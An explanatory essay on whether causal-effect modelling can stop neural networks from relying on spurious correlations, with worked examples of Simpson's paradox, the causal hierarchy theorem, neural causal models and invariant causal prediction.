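# Can Causal-Effect Modelling Stop Neural Networks from Mistaking Spurious Correlation for Causation?

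## Spurious correlation and causal effect, with a worked example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, with a target, the answer the developer wants. The measurable properties of an input are its features. Neural networks are good at finding features that correlate with the target. Some of these correlations exist because the feature causes the target. The others are spurious, and may exist because a third factor causes both, because the target causes the feature, because of how someone collected the data, or by chance.

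Spurious correlations can make a network fail unexpectedly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the now-standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can tell the two animals apart by the colour of the landscape. It will then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

Causal-effect modelling is one proposed remedy. A causal effect is the change in an outcome that comes from setting a variable to one value rather than another. A developer who can estimate such effects, or model what causes what, might be able to use the result to train, constrain or replace the predictor.

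### What standard training rewards

In standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, the developer picks a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the targets. An algorithm then adjusts the network to minimise the average loss on the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for the usual losses, the best predictor is a conditional expectation, which is the average target among examples that share the same input. With a yes-or-no target, this is the proportion of yeses, and calculating it takes no account of why the proportion has that value.

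Suppose that in every training photograph the animal's shape and the background indicate the same label. Networks that use only shape, only background or a mix of the two then produce the same outputs on the training data, and so have the same loss. Something other than the loss must therefore determine which rule a network learns. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) cites research suggesting that networks tend to learn simpler rules, and a rule based on a patch of green is presumably simpler than one based on the outline of a cow.

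A tie between the cause and the non-cause is the easier case. Often the non-cause predicts better, and standard training then favours it. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables. A cause X₁ varies at random, the target Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂, an effect of the target, equals Y plus a small amount of additional noise. If X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, then the predictor with the smallest squared error gives the cause a weight of 1/11 and the effect a weight of 10/11, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. Using both variables reduces the average squared error from 10, with X₁ alone, to about 0.9.

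The first predictor becomes unreliable when conditions change. If the variance is 20 instead of 10, the best weights become 1/21 and 20/21, whereas a predictor that uses only X₁ should give it a weight of exactly 1 in both cases. If someone sets X₂ to a million by hand, the first predictor's output rises to around 900,000, but Y does not change.

All of this is consistent with the theory behind standard training, which guarantees low error on new data from the same source under the same conditions. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stress in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that this guarantee no longer holds once someone intervenes or the conditions shift.

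### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients with the same illness, 500 severe cases and 500 mild. Its doctors gave a drug to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. The recoveries were as follows.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

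In the bottom row, the recovery rate is 14 percentage points lower with the drug than without it. Yet the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points among severe patients and by the same amount among mild patients. The reversal occurs because severe cases make up 80% of the drug group and only 20% of the other group, and severe patients recover less often with or without the drug. Severity here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. It influenced what the doctors prescribed and, separately, who got better.

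The drug's effect is the difference between the recovery rate if all 1,000 patients took it and the rate if none did. Half have severe cases and half have mild ones, so the rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% if everyone took the drug and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% if nobody did. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) describes a kidney-stone case with the same structure, where stone size affected both treatment and recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group. That can only happen if the two countries' cases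 had different mixes of ages.

A network trained on the hospital's records to predict recovery from the drug column alone would do best to output 58% for patients on the drug and 72% for the rest. These are the right odds for the next patient as long as the doctors keep prescribing as before, but using them to decide whether to take the drug would lead to the wrong choice. Adding severity as an input helps a lot, because the best outputs are then the four percentages in the upper rows, and a person could read the 10-point benefit off them. But that person must already know to hold severity fixed, and minimising the loss does not provide that knowledge.

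### Interventions and the adjustment formula

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast this with conditioning. Conditioning on the drug means looking only at the patients who happened to take it, while intervening means giving it to everybody. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where X happened to equal x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when somebody sets X to x. In the hospital, P(recovery | drug) is 58% and P(recovery | do(drug)) is 70%.

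A structural causal model makes the idea of an intervention precise. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. In the hospital example, severity depends only on noise, drug use depends on severity and noise, and recovery depends on severity, drug use and noise. Intervening on the drug means replacing the equation for drug use with "drug = 1" and leaving the other two unchanged.

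Two quantities survive this surgery. The share of patients at each severity, P(z), stays the same, because the drug does not alter how ill people were beforehand. The recovery rate for a given severity and treatment, P(y | x, z), also stays the same, because the equation for recovery is intact. Averaging the recovery rates over the severities gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

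The sum runs over all values z of the confounder. The raw comparison averages the same recovery rates but weights them by P(z | x), the mix of severities among those who took the drug, instead of P(z). This gives the misleading 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so the two sets of weights agree apart from chance and the raw comparison is correct.

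The formula is valid only under conditions that come from outside the data. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, states them in terms of a causal diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The variables in z must not be direct or indirect effects of x, and they must block every "back-door" path, which is any route between x and y that begins with an arrow into x. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains that, in practice, the second condition means no unmeasured confounder remains. If the hospital's doctors also favoured wealthier patients, and wealth speeds recovery, the 10-point estimate would be wrong, but the table would look the same. Every severity group must also include some patients on the drug and some off it, because otherwise one of the recovery rates cannot be calculated.

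Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse, as we can show by relabelling the rows of the hospital's table. Suppose the records held each patient's blood pressure at the end of the study instead of severity before treatment, with "high" for the upper row and "normal" for the row below. Suppose also that nothing that affects recovery influenced who got the drug. In this story the drug raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure hinders recovery, so holding blood pressure fixed leaves out part of the drug's harm. The correct figures are now the raw ones, 58% against 72%, and the drug is harmful, although every number in the table is the same as before. Pearl uses a similar pair of stories, one with gender and one with blood pressure, to argue that the choice between the combined table and the separate ones has to rest on causal knowledge. More records of the same kind would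 not settle it.

Adjustment can also create a correlation between independent variables. If we toss two coins many times and keep only the tosses where at least one landed tails, then whenever the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, though neither coin affects the other. Selecting on a common effect of two variables makes them correlate, whether an analyst filters the data on purpose or receives it already filtered.

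### Non-causal and unstable are different properties

A causal feature is an input variable that has a causal effect on the target, while an anti-causal feature is one that the target causes. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) uses disease as an example, with risk factors as causal features and diagnostic test results as anti-causal ones. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out that machine learning often predicts causes from effects. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and a digit recogniser infers the intention from the image.

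The direction of causation depends on what the target is. If the target is the label an annotator gave after looking at the image, the direction reverses and the image causes the label. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, regard this reversed direction as common in real datasets.

The word "spurious" is ambiguous for anti-causal features, such as a symptom used to predict a disease. Hiding a symptom does not cure the disease, so the correlation between them is spurious on the causal definition. But if the disease produces the symptom in the same way in every patient, the symptom may be a dependable sign in every hospital. Bell and Wang give an example from outside medicine, in which the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase drives both. Damming a bay would not change the brightness of the night, but a model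 that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

The cow classifier fails because the link between cows and grass is unstable, meaning that it changes between the training data and the place of use. When a trained network relies on an unstable correlation, researchers often call that correlation a shortcut. The metal marker in the corner of a chest X-ray can provide a shortcut if technicians at different hospitals place it differently. Many unstable correlations are non-causal, but causal ones can be unstable too. For example, an antibiotic causes recovery less often as bacteria become resistant.

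Even a good symptom is usually only partly stable across populations. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, everywhere. Where half of those tested have the disease, 90% of the people with the symptom have it. Where one in ten has the disease, only 50% do. The disease produces the symptom in the same way in both places, but the prediction from symptom to disease changes because it also depends on how common the disease is. A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct for it, so the symptom remains usable. Schölkopf and colleagues treat this as a general difference between predicting a cause from its effect and predicting an effect from its cause. When a feature causes the target, and the mechanism between them does not depend on how often each value of the feature occurs, a change in those frequencies gives no reason to expect a change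 in the prediction rule.

The machine-learning literature often treats the two properties as one. Arjovsky and colleagues define spuriousness by instability, calling a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, opens with the statisticians' definition, correlation without causation, but then formalises a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, although the tides and the symptom are both predictive. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers on the subject, of which 126 (44%) judged correlations by whether they generalise to new data and 12 (4%) used a causal definition. A paper could count under several headings.

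Which property matters depends on what the prediction is for. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that storks are a reasonable predictor of birth rates in Europe. A statistician who only wants to estimate a country's birth rate can use stork counts as long as the pattern holds, but they are no use to a minister who wants to raise it. Similarly, a network that estimates a patient's risk of heart failure from test results needs stable correlations. Whether exercise would lower that patient's risk is a causal question, and even a perfectly stable correlation can give the wrong answer to it.

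### Three things called causal-effect modelling

Researchers use the phrase, and similar ones, for three different activities. One is estimating effects in the world, as in the hospital example. This produces a number, such as "plus 10 points", that a randomised trial could check.

Causal-effect estimates can also be used to constrain a predictor. AutoACER, a method from Kumar and colleagues, estimates the causal effect of each attribute on the label, then trains the classifier with an extra penalty. The method changes one attribute of an input to make a counterfactual example and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The penalty is the squared difference between that change and the estimated effect. One of their datasets consists of tweets labelled by sentiment, where the author's race may correlate with the label without affecting it. If the estimated effect of race is zero,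 the penalty pushes the classifier towards giving the same output whichever race the wording suggests. For an attribute with a nonzero estimated effect, it pushes the output to change by that amount when the attribute changes. A wrong estimate therefore pushes the classifier towards the wrong behaviour.

The third activity is measuring how an input affects the network's own output, by changing that input, running the network again and recording the difference. This is an intervention without confounding, because the experimenter controls everything that goes into the calculation, but it is an intervention on software, not on patients. For example, switching the input from "no drug" to "drug" in the network trained on the drug column alone lowers the output from 72% to 58%. The causal effect of the input on the output is therefore exactly minus 14 points, even though the effect of the drug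 on patients is still plus 10.

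## What observational data cannot reveal, however large the network

In the hospital example, the same table supported opposite conclusions about the drug, depending on what its rows represented, and more records would not have shown which conclusion was right. The hospital's records are observational data, meaning that someone recorded what happened without intervening. A theorem from 2020 extends this limitation to observational data in general, and it holds for neural networks of any size.

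### Pearl's three levels

The theorem builds on a classification in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), which sorts questions into three levels by what it takes to answer them. Association questions are about what seeing one thing indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease, and they concern conditional probabilities, P(y | x). Intervention questions are about what will happen if somebody acts, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and they concern P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions, on the third level, are about what would have happened if something had been different in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

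On Pearl's account, answering a question at one level of the causal hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop's sales records cannot show what would happen if it doubled its prices. Even if prices were once that high, customers may react differently now unless market conditions are exactly the same.

Randomised trials let us answer questions on the second level, but often not those on the third. Suppose a trial finds that 80% of patients recover with a drug and 20% without it. The drug might make the difference for 60% of patients, while 20% recover either way and 20% stay ill either way. Or it might cure 80% and harm the other 20%, who would have recovered without it. Both accounts fit the trial's results. But among the patients who took the drug and recovered, a quarter would have recovered anyway on the first account, and none on the second. Further trials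 of this kind would not show which account is right because, as Pearl points out, nobody can rerun the experiment on the same patients without the drug.

Pearl concludes from this hierarchy that a machine-learning system stays on the first level if it optimises any property of the observed data without referring to anything outside them. Researchers had objected to his comparison of deep learning with curve-fitting because deep learning tries to avoid overfitting, whereas curve-fitting maximises fit. Pearl replies that the choice of objective does not matter, since both measure only the observed data.

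### One dataset, three possible mechanisms

A small example shows why. Let A and B be variables that each take the value 0 or 1. In the data, both values are equally common, and A and B are equal 80% of the time. At least three mechanisms could produce these data:

- A causes B. A fair coin sets A, and B copies A 80% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise.
- A hidden coin drives both. A copies a hidden fair coin exactly, and B matches the hidden coin 80% of the time without responding to A.
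- B causes A. A fair coin sets B, and A copies B 80% of the time.

| How often B = 1 | A causes B | Hidden coin drives both | B causes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| When A happens to be 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| When A happens to be 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| When somebody sets A to 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| When somebody sets A to 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% |

A network that learns to predict B from A receives the same examples in all three cases, so training from the same starting values produces the same network. For A = 1 it outputs 0.8, which is the best prediction under every mechanism as long as nobody interferes with A. If somebody sets A to 1, that estimate is correct if A causes B and wrong otherwise.

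Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives a short proof using the same three structures. A formula that takes only the observed distribution as input would receive the same input in all three cases. To always return the correct interventional probability, it would have to return both 0.8 and 0.5 for that input, which no function can do. The proof does not depend on the number of parameters or training examples, so increasing either does not remove the limitation.

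The data narrow the answer to a range. In half of all cases A was already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing. B = 1 in 80% of those cases, which contributes 40 percentage points. In the other half A was 0, and the data do not show what B would have been with A at 1, so this half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. The probability that B = 1 after somebody sets A to 1 therefore lies between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, the probability that B = 1 after somebody sets A to 0 lies between 10% and 60%. The effect of A on B could be anything from minus 20 to plus 80 points, so the data do not determine even whether it is positive or negative, and a larger dataset would not narrow this range.

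### The causal hierarchy theorem

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) restates the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, from a 2020 report by Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard. The second level "collapses" to the first if every structural causal model that gives the same answers as the data-generating model to all first-level questions also gives the same answers to all second-level questions. Observational data are then enough to work out the effect of any intervention. The third level can collapse to a lower one in the same sense. According to the theorem, the models for which any such collapse happens have measure zero among all structural causal models.

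The theorem uses Lebesgue measure, which generalises length, area and volume. A line across a square has zero area, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of being on the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points. In the theorem, each point of the space represents a group of causal models that agree on every question at all three levels.

In the A and B example, suppose A may affect B but B cannot affect A. In each case A is 0 or 1, and B responds to A in one of four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as A or the opposite of A. This makes eight combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so seven numbers fix the causal model, which can be treated as a point in seven-dimensional space. The observed table has four percentages that add up to 100, so it puts only three constraints on those seven numbers.

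Collapses can occur. If every patient who takes a drug recovers and nobody recovers without it, a trial can also answer the counterfactual question, because every patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug. But this requires six of the eight probabilities to be exactly zero, and a random point in the space has probability zero of meeting that condition. With two variables, the first two levels never collapse. The possible answers for "set A to 1" span a range as wide as the share of cases in which A was 0, and those for "set A to 0" span a range as wide as the share in which A was 1. These shares add up to 1, so at least one range has nonzero width.

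The theorem is weaker than it may sound. A failure to collapse means only that two models that fit the data differ on at least one interventional answer. They may agree on others, and any differences may be small. The set of rivals also includes every conceivable structural causal model, however implausible. Someone with good grounds for excluding most of them may find that the rest agree on the question at hand.

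### Networks built as causal models

With enough capacity, a neural network can approximate any function, and a structural causal model is a set of functions plus noise, so a network structured like a causal model might seem able to escape the theorem. Xia and colleagues pursue this idea with a neural causal model. It has a separate network for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. A noise input shared by two networks represents a hidden common cause of their variables. To simulate an intervention, the user replaces one variable's network with a constant and runs the others.

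Xia and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. They use this result to prove that the causal hierarchy theorem also applies to neural causal models. Suppose a causal model fits the observational data but differs from the true model in its predictions about interventions. Some neural causal model reproduces this incorrect model, and because it fits the observations perfectly, training on them gives no reason to reject it.

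In the two-variable example, one neural causal model could feed A into the network for B, and another could give the two networks a shared noise input and no other connection. Both can reach the lowest possible loss on the observational data. When the user sets A to 1, the first outputs B = 1 in 80% of runs and the second in 50%. Extra capacity doesn't help to choose between them, because the ambiguity comes from the data and the assumptions. If anything, a more flexible class of networks contains more models that fit the data but disagree about interventions.

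### What a causal diagram adds

A known causal diagram can remove the ambiguity by ruling out rival models. Xia and colleagues build the diagram into the wiring, so each variable's network receives only that variable's direct causes, and two networks share noise only where the diagram allows a hidden common cause. If the diagram has an arrow from A to B and no hidden common cause, every correctly wired model that fits the data gives an 80% probability that B = 1 when the user sets A to 1. If the diagram has a hidden common cause and no arrow, they all give 50%. Researchers call an effect identifiable when the data and the assumptions together determine its value.

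If a diagram has both an arrow from A to B and a hidden common cause of the two, the answer could still be anything from 40% to 90%. Whether a correct diagram settles the answer therefore depends on which connections it rules out. Xia and colleagues show that if it rules out all hidden common causes, and every combination of values occurs in the data, every interventional probability is identifiable.

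An analyst can sometimes estimate the effect of X on Y even when a hidden factor affects both. In the "front-door" diagram, X influences Y only through a recorded variable M, which the hidden factor does not affect directly. The analyst can then estimate the effect of X on M by comparing M across values of X without adjustment, estimate the effect of M on Y by adjusting for X, and combine the two.

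Neural causal models can also test whether an effect is identifiable. Xia and colleagues train two copies of a model with the same structure on the same data. Both are trained to fit the observations, but one also maximises the estimated effect while the other minimises it. If the two estimates agree, the effect is identifiable and equals their shared value. If a gap persists, the data and the causal diagram do not determine the effect. Xia and colleagues prove that this method works given perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

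They tested the method on simulated data from eight small causal models with binary variables, four with an identifiable effect and four without. The gap shrank slowly towards zero in the identifiable cases but grew quickly and stayed large in the others. For the identifiable effects, they also compared their model with an ordinary generative network fitted to the same observations, treating the ordinary network's conditional probabilities as causal effects. Both models fitted the observations better as the sample grew, but the ordinary network correctly estimated the effect in only one of the four cases, where the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal.

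This is good evidence that the causal assumptions were responsible for the result, though the experimenters gave the method the correct diagram each time. Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply the diagram. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) that in some high-dimensional settings a full diagram is hard to specify and optimisation also becomes difficult.

Data can sometimes refute a causal diagram. A missing arrow may imply that two variables are independent, perhaps once a third is held fixed, which an analyst can check. But Pearl shows that the diagram behind the basic adjustment formula has no such implications. It connects three variables in the same way as severity, drug and recovery in the hospital example. Because arrows connect every pair, the diagram is compatible with any pattern of correlations among the three, so the data cannot test the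 assumptions on which the estimate depends.

Even a correct causal diagram may not be enough when some combinations of causes never occur in the data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on error in this situation, even for a learner that already knows each variable's direct causes. Suppose two models both fit the data perfectly but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. Any prediction about one of those interventions contradicts at least one of the models. The learner's error rates under the two models therefore add up to at least 40%, so under at least one model it is wrong at least 20% of the time. More data do not lower this bound as long as the missing combinations never appear.

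The cow classifier has this problem if no training photograph shows a cow on a beach. Khanzadeh and colleagues give a similar example with trained networks. They used images of three handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and made the ink's hue track digit size. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when they edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Labels based on hue differ from the shape-based labels equally often, which suggests that the networks relied on hue. Testing on held-out data could not have revealed this, because the shape-based and hue-based labels matched there.

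### Does ordinary probability suffice?

Pearl concludes that machine learning needs causal models with their own notation and rules. In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) contrast his view with that of the statistician Andrew Gelman. They quote Pearl as saying that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". In a 2019 review of a book that Pearl co-wrote, Gelman found it "baffling" that Pearl and his colleagues kept taking statistical problems and complicating them with a causal structure.

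Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly agree with Gelman. They argue that ordinary probability can answer any causal question, provided the model covers both the observed world and the world in which somebody intervenes. Their main example has three variables: the initial severity of a headache, the dose of aspirin taken and how long the headache lasts. Initial severity is a confounder, as in the hospital example, so dose and duration can rise together even if aspirin helps.

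Their method adds a second set of the same three variables for the intervened world and specifies how the two sets relate. In the intervened world, the dose no longer depends on severity. The distribution of severity is the same in both worlds, and so is the distribution of duration for a given severity and dose. The standard rules of probability then give the expected duration in the intervened world from data on the observed one. The calculation averages over severity exactly as the adjustment formula does, without needing the do-notation. With the parameter values in their plots, doubling the assigned dose halves the expected duration, while people who chose to take twice as much had headaches that lasted about 55% longer.

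Their case about language is convincing, and it also shows that the causal content goes into the modeller's assumptions. To apply the method to A and B, the modeller must state how B behaves when somebody sets A. The modeller can write that B still matches A 80% of the time or that B does not depend on A, and both are consistent with the rules of probability. The data contain no cases where somebody set A, so they cannot be used to choose between the two statements. Pearl would express this choice by drawing or omitting an arrow.

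Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept this, writing that causal questions need significant modelling assumptions and that Pearl's warnings against reading effects off conditional probabilities are well founded. They consider the dispute mainly semantic, because Pearl's side uses "statistical" to mean only associations among the observed variables, whereas statisticians have long worked with assumptions and with changing conditions. They don't propose to abandon Pearl's tools, and they treat the do-notation as a convenient shorthand for a joint model of both worlds. Both sides therefore agree that the observed distribution alone does not determine what an intervention would do, which is the point that matters for a neural network.

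Joint models and structural causal models differ in substance only on the third level. Suppose a friend took some aspirin, had a long headache, and wonders whether a larger dose would have ended it sooner. Structural causal models normally keep every noise term the same in the real and imagined cases. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this assumption is sometimes wrong. Noise that represents the friend's weight or general health should carry over, but if the noise represents small variations in how much drug a tablet contains, there is little reason to expect a different tablet to vary in the same way. A joint model lets the modeller choose which noise the two cases share.

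### Must neural networks confuse correlation with causation?

The theorem limits what observational data can justify without further assumptions, but it does not imply that neural networks must mistake correlation for causation. It does not determine which of the models that fit the data a network will learn, so a network may learn the right one by luck or because its design happens to favour it. The network that outputs 0.8 gives the correct interventional answer if A causes B, but its training data contain no evidence that A causes B.

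Pearl's own claims are conditional. Xia and colleagues quote a passage from *The Book of Why*, which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, saying that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions as long as they use only first-level (observational) data and have no causal model. This claim does not cover systems that have a causal model or use data from higher levels.

Experiments remove the first limit. If someone sets A at random and records B, the hidden coin no longer influences A. An ordinary network trained on the results will learn a probability of 0.8 if A causes B and 0.5 if it does not, so standard training gives the correct causal answer without any special architecture. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of their actions by playing with the things around them. Xia and colleagues similarly note that reinforcement learning systems learn by acting and can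 often intervene on their surroundings.

Experiments usually need assumptions too, at least for predicting interventions that nobody has tried. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations. It repeatedly selects an intervention on which the candidates disagree, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. If the true model was among the original candidates, then once the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention, their predictions for those interventions are all correct. In the digit task, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. However, the guarantee of correct predictions could fail without warning when a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty additional random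 interventions exposed 69% of the affected guarantees.

Prior knowledge can also rule out rival causal explanations. If A always happens before B, then B does not cause A, although a hidden common cause could still explain the correlation. Data from several environments can help too, given assumptions about what stays the same between them.

How far the theorem applies to a network therefore depends on how its training data were produced. Thomas uses the theorem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks trained on more and more data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. He argues that a representation learned purely from observation could not answer interventional questions by itself, however much data it was trained on, and that any component able to answer them would need its own causal assumptions. The argument is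 sound for purely observational data, but it is less clear that it applies to language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments.

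## What causal assumptions guarantee, and when they fail

Causal assumptions can guarantee a limit on a predictor's error, even under conditions that the training data didn't cover. The guarantee holds if the mechanism that produces the target stays fixed and the predictor uses only the target's direct causes. Such a predictor loses some accuracy under conditions like those in training, and the guarantee is much less secure when an algorithm must infer from data which features are the causes.

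### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose the target Y equals some function of its direct causes plus noise that averages zero. People may intervene on any of the features, including the causes, as long as they leave that function and the noise alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the standard result for this situation. The predictor that applies the causal function to the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over all such interventions:

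θ_causal = arg min_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

θ stands for the predictor's adjustable values, ℓ is the loss, and Q ranges over every distribution that results from setting the features to fixed values. Statisticians call such a predictor minimax because it minimises the maximum error.

The proof for squared error is short. Suppose someone sets the value of every feature. Y then equals the causal function at those values plus noise with variance s. If a predictor's output differs from the causal function by d, its expected squared error is s + d². The causal predictor has d = 0 everywhere, so its error is s whatever values the features are set to. Any other predictor has a nonzero d for at least one setting, and its error there is larger than s.

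The features must include every direct cause of Y, and the mechanism must be the same where the model is used as in the training data. Learning the causal function by regression also requires that Y and its causes have no hidden confounder. Because the result compares worst cases, it matters in practice only if the non-causal features could realistically shift by a large amount.

### The price of protection

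In the three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The example shows the trade-off when X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. Regression on X₁ and X₂ gives each a weight of 1/2, and the average squared error is 0.5. Regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1, and the error is 1.0, the variance of the noise in Y.

Suppose someone sets X₂ to random values with variance 3, independently of Y. X₂ also had variance 3 in training, so an analyst who checked only that column would not notice the change. The two-variable predictor's error rises to 2.0, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1.0.

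| Average squared error | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Noise in X₂ rises to variance 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X₂ set independently, variance 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| X₂ set independently, variance 100 | 26.25 | 1.0 |

The causal predictor therefore has twice the error of the two-variable predictor under ordinary conditions, but no change to X₂ can increase its error. Which predictor is better depends on the shift. If X₂ is still an effect of Y but becomes noisier, the two-variable predictor has the lower error until the variance of the noise has tripled. If someone overrides X₂ as in the third row, but in fewer than a third of cases, the two-variable predictor still has the lower average error. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in synthetic experiments, where causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift. How strong shifts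 are in practice has to be measured.

If the other assumptions fail, the causal predictor can be the worse choice even after a large shift. Suppose the noise in Y includes the influence of an unrecorded cause, whose average moves from 0 to 3 in a new hospital. The error of the predictor that uses only X₁ rises from 1 to 10. The error of the two-variable predictor rises to 2.75, because X₂ is an effect of Y and so provides some information about the missing cause. A change in the mechanism has a similar effect. If X₁ starts to lower Y by as much as it used to raise it, the errors are 5 for X₁ alone and 1.5 for the two variables together.

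The linear example also relies on an unstated condition about range. A developer who has only seen values of X₁ between −3 and 3 can predict Y at X₁ = 50 because she assumes a straight line. A neural network fitted to the same data could predict anything at 50. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make this condition explicit for images in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*. In their model, core factors, such as an animal's shape, determine the label, and they combine with non-core factors, such as the background, to produce the image. They prove that a network generalises optimally to a new domain if its output does not depend on the non-core factors, it has the lowest possible loss on the training domain, and every value of the core factors in the new domain also occurs in training. Such a network would recognise a familiar breed of cow on a beach, but the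 theorem does not cover a breed whose shape never appeared in the training photographs.

### Finding the causes by looking for invariance

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which features are causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fixed mechanism to look for them. If nobody intervenes on Y, the relationship between Y and its complete set of direct causes is the same in every environment, such as different hospitals, years or laboratory conditions. A set of variables whose relationship with Y changes between environments therefore cannot be the complete set of direct causes.

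Their algorithm, invariant causal prediction, regresses Y on every subset of the variables, including the empty one, and tests whether the weights and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. It discards any subset that fails the test at a chosen significance level, such as 5%, and returns only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

We can work through the procedure by hand on the linear example. Environment A has the training conditions above, and environment B is identical except that X₁ has variance 4. With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

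| Variables used | Environment A | Environment B | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | No |
| X₁ | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | weight 2/3, error 2/3 | weight 5/6, error 5/6 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 1/2 and 1/2, error 1/2 | weights 1/2 and 1/2, error 1/2 | Yes |

Two subsets pass the test, and X₁ is the only variable in both, so the algorithm correctly returns X₁. One of them is the pair X₁ and X₂, which passes because nothing that differs between A and B changes the link between Y and X₂. A developer who kept the more accurate of the two subsets, instead of taking their overlap, would have kept X₂, which does not cause Y.

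A valid 5% test wrongly discards the true set of causes at most 5% of the time. Whenever the true set survives, the output can contain only its members, because the output is the overlap of all the surviving sets. The algorithm therefore guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that every variable in its output is a direct cause, however many subsets it has tested.

This guarantee protects against false claims but does not ensure that the algorithm finds any causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset is not rejected and the output is empty, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. The output is also empty if environment B differs from A only in the noise in X₂, because Y then has the same distribution in both. The algorithm can identify more causes when the environments are more varied.

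Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied clearly more in the experiments that knocked out other genes than in the purely observational data, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, they could no longer detect a difference, which makes the second gene a plausible cause. They did not need to know which variables the knockouts had affected. In general, the analyst only has to know which environment each example came from. Even a careless grouping of the data leaves the guarantee intact, although it makes causes harder to find.

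An analyst with only one source of data may also split it, provided she splits on a variable that Y does not affect, such as something that happened before Y. Splitting on an effect of Y can destroy the invariance that the method tests for.

Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases where Y and its predictors have no hidden common causes. Their method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes. A table of patient records has such variables, but a photograph consists of pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels cause an animal to be a cow. Even if that question made sense, the number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, and 20 variables already have more than a million subsets.

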